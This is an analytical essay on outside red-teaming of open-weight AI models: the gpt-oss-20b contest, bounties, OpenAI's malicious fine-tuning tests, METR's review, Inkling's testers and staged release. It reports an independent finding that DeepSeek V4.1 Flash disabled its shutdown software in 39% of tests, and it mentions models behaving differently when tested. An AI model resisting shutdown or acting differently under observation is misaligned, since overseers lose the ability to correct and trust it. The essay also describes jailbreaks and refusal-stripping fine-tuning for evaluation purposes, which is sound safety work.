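Ye and colleagues conclude that companies mostly train models to recognise attacks they have already seen. If so, patches to hosted models will also keep missing new attacks.

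Even an entry the judges recognised could contain errors. They gave Durner an honourable mention, mainly for work on how gpt-oss-20b behaves when it detects a test. Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* corrects a chart from the submission in which a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of an effect. Durner also found that results varied a lot between companies hosting the model, and even from one run to the next. A company that reads about a flaw in the model should therefore repeat the test on its own system before deciding how much to worry.

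### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI does not seem to have revised the published weights. In December 2025, the folder of original weights on the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-20b* showed a single upload, from August. In April 2026, OpenAI still described the two gpt-oss models there as its new open-weight language models, and the site listed 7.35 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b, a count that normally covers one month. The model card on OpenAI's own site still had its original date in June 2026, so there is no sign of a correction like the one made to OLMo's card.

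OpenAI promised in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) to publish a report on the contest and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Neither seems to have appeared. OpenAI's Hugging Face page displayed ten of its 13 data sets in April 2026, and none of the ten came from the contest. The tests would have helped anyone who had fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b find out which of its flaws their version had inherited.

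OpenAI released two more open models on 29 October 2025, three weeks after the workshop. They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to check content against a written policy, so a deployer could use one as a filter. The summary of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) compares the new models' safety with that of the originals but does not mention the contest. OpenAI may have used the contest's findings in these models or its closed ones without saying so.

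Much of what the entrants learned became public anyway. The rules kept findings private only until the deadline, and several teams turned their entries into papers. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) uses three attacks for comparison that other people had described on social media or a blog while the contest was still running. Its researchers ran some of their tests on a gaming graphics card, so many deployers could check the results without renting special equipment.

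### Was the contest looking for the right things?

Two days after the contest opened, Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised OpenAI for asking the public to help but questioned its focus on new vulnerabilities. Weedon, who has led red-teaming at a games company, pointed to harms that were already familiar, including child abuse images, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and said it was unclear which known problems OpenAI had dealt with.

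Weedon also mentions that models work less well in some languages, as gpt-oss-20b does. OpenAI reported that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model averaged about 76% on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages but scored only 50% in Yoruba. These scores were public on launch day, so an entrant who reported the gap would have earned little for novelty. The test measures knowledge, not safety, but *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) covers language-related safety problems and cites the contest. Language also limited the DEF CON event. On the second day the organisers required reports in English because the panel had trouble judging answers in Japanese and Korean.

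One good reply to the complaint about novelty is that OpenAI doesn't need a $500,000 contest to learn that its model is weak in Yoruba, since it already has a test for that. Outsiders add more when they find something nobody had thought to test. When the DEF CON bounty paid for familiar problems, the panel soon had to deal with a large number of similar jailbreaks. Durner, who did not intend the winning entry as proof that gpt-oss-20b was a bad release, agrees with the organisers that the model is suitable for studying a new class of systems and how to measure their behaviour. The later results on GPT-5 support this view.

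The reply does not address Weedon's other complaint. Weedon wanted OpenAI to explain which risks it chose to reduce, why, and whether the findings led to real changes or only to more documents. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a contest makes anyone safer or is "accountability theater". The missing report makes this criticism stronger now than when Weedon wrote it.

### What a payment buys on a closed model

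On 25 August 2025, the day before the gpt-oss deadline, OpenAI opened applications for a bounty on GPT-5, which it runs on its own servers. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions on biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000. OpenAI chose who could take part, and a confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

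For that money, OpenAI gets the chance to block the jailbreak for all of its users before anyone else hears about it. Secrecy is reasonable when the jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but other companies may not learn of a weakness in their own models, and the public can't check whether OpenAI fixed it. Anthropic has similar terms in its paid programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, though not in its newer, unpaid channel for Fable 5.

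The same bargain would make little sense for most flaws in an open model, because a confidentiality agreement would keep the finding from deployers who could still protect themselves. Except for weapons-related findings, OpenAI's contest rules were much better suited to open weights, since entrants could publish and earned credit for tools others could use.

OpenAI offered twice as much for each winning entry on gpt-oss-20b as for the top prize on GPT-5. A large contest on launch day is also good publicity, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI valued flaws in the open model more highly. The prizes were still large for the field. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, had called an earlier contest on AI agents the largest to date, with $171,800 in prizes from sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

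### What the money can buy on an open model

When a developer pays people to find flaws in published weights, the findings are mostly useful to others. Deployers learned from the gpt-oss contest that they should test complete agents, and that results may change when they switch hosting companies. They could learn from the DEF CON event to check how their filter issues a refusal. These lessons help only if deployers hear about them, and 600 separate write-ups are a poor way to tell a busy company what to do. A short report and a ready-made set of tests would have reached more deployers and cost little compared with the prizes.

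Deployers would gain more if bounties also paid for defences. A developer could reserve some of the prize money for filters that block a reported attack without refusing too many harmless requests, and publish the best ones. Deployers could then install these filters, which are the closest thing to a patch that most downloaded copies will get.

Bug bounties could plausibly improve later models, but neither programme has yet produced public evidence of this. A developer could produce some fairly easily by running the confirmed attacks against its next model and publishing the results beside those for the old one. If the same attacks still worked, outsiders would at least know that the developer had not used the findings it paid for.

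There is better evidence that the bounties trained testers, though it comes from a few people's experiences. At DEF CON, the security engineer learned to turn single jailbreaks into evidence of a systematic failure, and the winner of the best-report prize learned to question the claims in a model card instead of only attacking the model. Durner practiced running models on private hardware and learned enough statistics to reject some results that had looked convincing. Victoria Westerhoff, who directs AI red-teaming at Microsoft, told Infosecurity Magazine (2025) that she hopes interest in AI will bring people from fields such as neuroscience and national security into this work.

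Some of these testers would have learned the same skills without a bounty, and the winners included an established company and a university team. But Ye and Cui were independent researchers when they published their follow-up at a leading machine-learning conference. The methods they developed on open weights can help others test models before their release.

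## What have outside testers changed before an open release?

OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b began too late to influence what the company published. A few outsiders had been involved earlier, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of the larger gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI improved some of those tests in response. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its Inkling model after four outside organisations had tested it. There is no public evidence that outsiders changed the weights of gpt-oss-120b or Inkling, or the decision to publish them.

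### Testing modified versions

A developer that serves a model through an API can test the product as customers will use it. People who have an open model's weights can remove safeguards or add abilities, so its developer also has to test versions it never intends to release.

Refusals can keep a test from showing how useful a model would be to someone who removed them. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about biological threats, and gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on it because it always refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

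Further training can also add abilities. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities, with two hours allowed for each, while GLM-5.3 solved 105. Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than it expected. Few attackers could match Z.ai's money and expertise, but anyone who tested only the published GLM-5.2 would have greatly underestimated what a skilled team could make from it.

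The result of such a test depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this vague and wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring result by assuming a weak attacker, and nobody could compare its result with another company's.

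### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI trained its own model to be harmful, a method called malicious fine-tuning, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one.

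The tests measured whether gpt-oss-120b could reach what OpenAI's safety policy defines as "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also tracks whether models could speed up AI research, but it left that area out of the fine-tuning because it thought the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training would not change this.

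OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High, so a model that did worse than o3 was probably below High too. The comparison with the open models measured marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

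In biology, the extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a new test of this skill, built from procedures that scientists had used themselves and were not available online. No model reached 36.4%, the cutoff for the top fifth of 12 experts with doctorates.

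The fine-tuned model was generally better at biology than the open models, though often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network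 probably could not.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

These results seem a reasonable estimate of what a capable attacker could have done in August 2025. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outsiders had. It did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss-120b was relative to them. But OpenAI's training dataset was fairly small, and its cybersecurity examples included no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The estimate will become less reliable as training methods improve, because the published weights will remain available.

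Marginal risk has a more basic problem, because it can fall without the model becoming any safer. When SecureBio did its work, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available for comparison, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI ran its own comparison and found that they performed about as well as its fine-tuned model. Releasing gpt-oss-120b now appeared to add little risk, although the model had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level this way even if no single release adds much, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

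### METR's review of the tests

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. METR says it received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The early results were also for o4-mini, so METR had to judge whether the method would work on gpt-oss-120b without seeing it applied to that model. The reviewers could then question OpenAI's researchers in a session that the company says lasted an hour.

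OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk and either help bring out the model's dangerous abilities or add a test of them. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines allowed suggestions for reducing the risk, but the final version did not. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights, and METR did not assess that question.

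METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR reasoned that this test might determine whether a model counted as High. It asked OpenAI to check the test more carefully. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

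OpenAI also trained the malicious model on more tasks of this kind and added the new laboratory test. It described its hypothetical attacker more clearly and reported how many failures came from refusals rather than lack of ability. These changes made it easier to tell whether a low score meant the model was weak or OpenAI had not tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations done and one partly done, and counting that one as adopted would give nine. In its model card, OpenAI now gives only a combined figure for all the outside reviewers, saying that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

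The recommendation OpenAI only partly met was probably the most important. METR wanted it to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment that also considers possible attacks and available safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal them or the reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore help improve the tests without being able to check what result would have stopped the release.

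OpenAI rejected some of the other reviewers' urgent recommendations too. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same thing. Another was to measure how much an open model could help someone by answering the questions that closed models refuse. This matters for marginal risk because an attacker can use several models together. OpenAI argued that the measurement would show little because its tests mostly replace dangerous questions with harmless substitutes, which closed models rarely refuse. That may be true of those tests, but it leaves the reviewers' question unanswered.

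METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, and the published account still criticises OpenAI over the thresholds. But readers can't see exactly how the paper changed after the review, and those changes are the best evidence of what the reviewers achieved.

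### Inkling and its four outside testers

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and sound. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published about two weeks later, describes in-house tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study.

Four organisations got early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people on topics including suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

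This testing was much broader than METR's review, and the testers had the model itself, but the published result is much less detailed. Thinking Machines says the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. It gives no scores from the four organisations and doesn't say what they recommended or what it did in response.

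Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. Without their refusals, the models were still comparable to other open models in the weapons and cybersecurity tests. Thinking Machines calls this a search for worst-case abilities, but the study as described was less demanding than OpenAI's, which also trained the model to get better at dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of their improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from training the model to use a web browser. A study that only removes refusals could therefore miss much of what a more skilled attacker might achieve.

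Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says even less about the outside testing. It doesn't name the four organisations, and it says the company "applied mitigations to reduce risks before release" without saying what the mitigations were. It says Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play or worded indirectly, and advises deployers to add a filter. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

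Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That is plausible, since Inkling scored below several of them on many general benchmarks. But if every developer compares its model with what people can already download, the least careful developers set the standard for the rest.

### Evidence, model and decision

Advice from outside reviewers of gpt-oss-120b led OpenAI to run new tests, correct old ones and report its results more fully. The advice also affected how OpenAI trained a malicious version of the model, which it never released. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any change to the published weights as a result of the review.

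There is also no sign that the reviewers changed the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing but made the final decision without external oversight. It isn't clear whether the reviewers' advice contributed to the delay.

With Inkling, it's hard to identify even a change to the evidence. The four organisations produced findings that Thinking Machines would not otherwise have had, and the unspecified mitigations may have come from their work. According to Willison, the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing the model, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 30 July. But the company may have planned that delay all along, and has not said that a tester's finding caused it.

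A test can be useful without changing anything. If four competent organisations look for serious dangers and find none, the developer has a better reason to release the model. The public could rely on that reason more if it knew beforehand which findings would stop the release, but neither company published specific limits.

Late testing also leaves little time for lasting changes to the model. A developer can strengthen refusals quickly, but other people can remove them almost as quickly. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, because it is harder to restore knowledge the model never learned. But this means training the model again, and training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end processors. Reviewers can't usefully ask for retraining if their suggestions must take no more than 14 business days to carry out.

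Even then, the result might disappoint. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss-120b and filtered out hazardous material. They compared the model with o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found that the reduction had no substantial effect on biology scores. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that studies of more thorough filtering have had better results. In those studies, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added protections afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Outsiders who want to influence the weights should therefore get involved before the main training begins.

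### Chinese open models in 2026

SemiAnalysis's review found that few Chinese releases come with published safety results. For 813 of the models, it found no safety disclosure, according to China Economic Review. The results it found include companies' own tests, so published outside testing must be at least as rare.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest example of a safety delay. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights three weeks after the announcement. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given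 safety as a public reason for delaying an open release (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, so outsiders took part before the release. But the model card reports only the model's capabilities, including at cyberattacks, and contains no safety results from the partners or Z.ai. Z.ai said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The delay may have helped the partners find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software, but it doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards.

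The assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute came at about the right time, just before the planned release of the weights. But there is no sign that Moonshot AI changed the model because of it.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public API, finishing eight days after DeepSeek released the model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown. Anyone who runs the model as an agent can add that instruction, so the finding has some practical value.

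DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 sets more formal conditions for publishing weights. For each of four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control), DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest existing open model and with leading closed ones. ChinaTechNews describes three levels:

- At L1, the model is weaker than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.
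- At L2, it matches or beats that model but has not caught up with the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse the risk further, reduce it, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- At L3, it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents that the model stays safely below the company's limits for unacceptable risk.

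Judging each area separately is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at cyberattacks. DeepSeek's planned tests without its hosted filters should show how the downloaded model behaves before anyone alters it. But the tests will miss much of what users could do with the weights unless DeepSeek also removes the model's refusals and tries malicious fine-tuning.

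Outsiders have only a small part in DeepSeek's reported procedure. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from departments such as management, safety, law and product development. Liu (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally separate from those who manage its release, which should reduce the pressure on the evaluators. Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model. But DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety analysis of the most capable models, so outsiders may have trouble checking its decisions.

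### What the November 2026 framework asks for

Tse and colleagues, in a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, propose a framework that is more demanding than current practice. They call malicious fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release. They say developers should also test whether safeguards survive other ways of altering the model, since most existing safeguards don't. Developers should retest the affected parts after any significant change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

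Under the framework, auditors of open models need full access to the weights and internal states. METR's review of gpt-oss-120b would fall well short of this, since METR worked from documents. Full access makes particular sense for an open release because attackers will have the same access once the weights are public.

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model openly if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should stay unpublished until the developer has reassessed it. The limits should be stricter for open models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add protections after release.

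The framework recommends third-party audits only for releases that exceed the best closed models. For releases that equal them, it recommends standard evaluations and shared safety guidance, and releases well below that level need lighter checks. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so few releases would need an audit. Yet a model several months behind can still be dangerous, as GLM-5.3's cyberattack abilities show.

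Z.ai's part in the project is encouraging because it means a major developer has publicly backed these standards. It also gives the company an interest in how the framework describes Z.ai's work. The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of controlled access before publication. It also recommends releasing detailed model cards and evaluation data with the weights, but GLM-5.3's card doesn't meet that recommendation on safety.

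### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues write that under the Act's code of practice, developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the models have open licences. The code is voluntary, and it also asks companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A downstream company can become responsible for a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk.

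California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. As Zhang explains, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks. Large developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they don't have to use any. The duties depend on the size of the developer and of the training run, so they apply whether or not the weights are public.

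New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An annual audit could find that a company's testing is poor, but it might come months after the company has published a model's weights.

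## Can many outsiders test a model before its weights are published?

Thousands of people can test a model before its weights are public if the developer first runs it on its own servers. Testers can send it requests, and some companies also let them fine-tune it. The developer keeps control of the weights and can still decide not to publish them. Thinking Machines did this with a new model in November 2026. Examining the inside of a model is harder to arrange because testers normally need the weights, and each extra person who has them might leak them.

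Developers have good reason to want more testers. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within three days of its public release, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Ordinary users exposed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend. Staged release can give developers this kind of scrutiny while they can still repair the model or withhold its weights.

### The stages before publication

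A developer usually starts by inviting a few testers. They may get the model itself, as the four organisations that tested Inkling did, or mostly documents, as METR did with gpt-oss-120b. The developer sets their deadline and decides whether they may alter the model or look inside it.

It can then open a monitored API to the public. Anyone who signs up can try jailbreaks, build an agent on the model, or use it for ordinary work and notice when it goes wrong. They cannot change the model or see its internals. They also may not know exactly what they are testing, because an interface can hide extra layers such as content filters, and the model behind it can change without notice (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025).

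Hidden filters are a particular problem when the developer plans to publish the weights, because people who download the model can run it without the filters. If the developer turns them off to make the test realistic, the hosted model becomes much easier to misuse, and the main protection left is monitoring accounts and closing those that abuse it. Even then, as the UK AI Security Institute explains, testing inputs and outputs cannot show what the model might do after somebody modifies it.

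Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders test some of those modifications. Customers of Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines, supply the data and decide how to train the model, and the company's servers run the training. The weights stay with the company, which can monitor customers and cut them off. A tester could use such a service to find out how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, or how much it improves the model's performance on a dangerous task, but would not normally see the model's internal activity.

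Outsiders are especially useful for testing defences against malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that developers of these defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. One step can use many examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues clearly think the original claims are too optimistic. The result also depends on the training data, the method and many settings, and no single team has the resources to try every combination.

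If a developer offers hosted fine-tuning as a step towards publishing a model, Casper and colleagues expect it to allow harmful training data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights. Misusers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But someone planning a serious crime could wait for the weights and do the training in private, so a developer that sees little misuse on its service can't conclude that there will be little after publication.

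The developer can also give the weights to vetted researchers, who can retrain the model by any method and study its internal activity. Ye and Cui needed this kind of access to explain why their attack on gpt-oss-20b worked. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models.

Once a model's weights are published, people can test it without permission, but they still need computing power. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. Fully fine-tuning the model takes about eight times as much memory as running the compressed version. Testers can rent the equipment or use cheaper training methods, and many send requests to a hosting company instead. Outsiders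 could therefore have done much of their post-publication testing earlier, on the developer's own servers.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest for fear of misuse. It published two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes the decision to withhold the full model as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases.

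At each step, outsiders could freely examine and alter the published version, but it was weaker than the one OpenAI was still deciding whether to release. Tests of a weaker version can miss an ability that appears only in the largest one. OpenAI also lost control of the timetable when two computer-science graduates published their own reproduction of the full model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

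Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, when approved researchers had barely had time to start testing, someone posted a link on the online forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

### Inkling-Small and gpt-oss

Thinking Machines announced a preview of Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 and published the weights 15 days later. The public doesn't seem to have been able to try the model in between. When it announced the preview, Thinking Machines gave test scores but mentioned no way to use the model, although it offered the larger Inkling for chat and fine-tuning that day.

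The model changed considerably during those 15 days. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the preview was an earlier version, which the company then trained for two more weeks on programming tasks. The company's figures show that the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 52.7% to 64.7%. Its safety score on FORTRESS, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests about weapons and violence, fell from 75.6% to 71.6%, while its score for answering similar-looking harmless requests rose from 94.1% to 96.9%.

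The four-point fall in refusals could be partly chance, and the company doesn't attribute any of these changes to outside testers. But anyone who tested only the preview would have tested a model that was worse at programming and perhaps a little more cautious than the published one. A developer can avoid this by finishing training before the last round of outside tests, or by repeating the important tests on the final model.

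OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 was slightly longer. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a launch planned for the following week. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* reports that he wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, and did not open the model to public testing during the wait. Meanwhile, Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking, one of the rival models that made releasing gpt-oss-120b appear to add little risk.

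### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines published a policy after the first Inkling releases that proposed giving outsiders much more access before a model's weights are published. Trusted defenders would use a model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders would fine-tune it to build protective tools, vetted safety researchers would study its internals, and the public would get monitored access. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and might never publish the weights.

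Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should make it pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Without such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether the company is following its policy or just choosing a convenient release date.

The company applied the policy to its next model, Inkling 2 Small, on 5 November 2026. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the public could chat with the model and fine-tune it on Tinker from the first day, but could not yet download the weights or their own modified versions. The company had already tested early versions on OpenCode, a programming tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha, to see how well the model handled real programming work, not whether it was safe.

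Outsiders could now measure the model before its weights were public. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on launch day, reports a hallucination rate of 27% for the model, down from 61% for Inkling-Small. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The result is useful to a company choosing a model, but it has little to do with the danger of publishing the weights.

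Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside organisations had finished safety testing and red-teaming. It has since published them, according to its *What's new*, which mentions no changes resulting from those tests or from public use.

Testers may notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery within a week, but that is much too short to count on finding one like DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet, which CrowdStrike reported ten months after the model's release. The company also announced the publication week before the tests were complete, which suggests that it expected no serious problems and may have made it harder to stop publication if testers found one.

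The short wait may still have been reasonable for this model. In a comparison by Thinking Machines, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was already open, scored higher on five of six programming and research tests, though only slightly on one. A model far ahead of every open one would need a longer public stage, because people could not already get similar abilities elsewhere.

### Can testers have the weights without being able to leak them?

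Since the LLaMA leak, a developer has to assume that one of its vetted testers could leak the weights. Researchers are looking for ways to give testers more access without giving them a complete, usable copy of the model. Casper and colleagues consider ordinary trials with a limited group technically straightforward, but they list unsolved problems with three more elaborate methods.

In split deployment, the developer keeps part of the model on its servers and gives the user the rest, so a leak of the user's part would not expose the whole model. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and researchers don't know how much harder this gets as the model grows or the developer withholds more of it. The method is also slow, because the user's computer and the developer's servers have to communicate for each small piece of text the model generates.

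Hardware locking would make a model run only on approved, secure chips. The developer could then give out the weights, but many testers could not afford the special equipment. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking would be useful outside a few niche cases.

The developer could also release an encrypted model and require users to send their inputs to the developer for encryption. This relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion, more than a thousand times too many.

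Even if these methods worked, they would not give testers everything that publication does. Someone with half a model can't freely study or retrain the other half. For now, it seems more practical to let a few researchers study the full weights on computers the developer controls, and to offer everyone else hosted fine-tuning. The researchers would still have to trust the developer not to interfere with their work.

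### The price of waiting

Hosting a model before publishing its weights costs a developer less if the developer can sell access in the meantime. Thinking Machines makes money from Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning as a step towards publication. A university group that wants to publish a model may not have the servers or staff to run it for thousands of strangers first.

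Waiting also hurts people who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to another company. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones, so a three-month hosted stage could nearly double that delay. If a competitor published an equally capable model during those three months, both the hospital and criminals could use that instead, and the developer would have lost users while preventing very little misuse. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move quickly, because defenders learn less that is useful from an outdated model.

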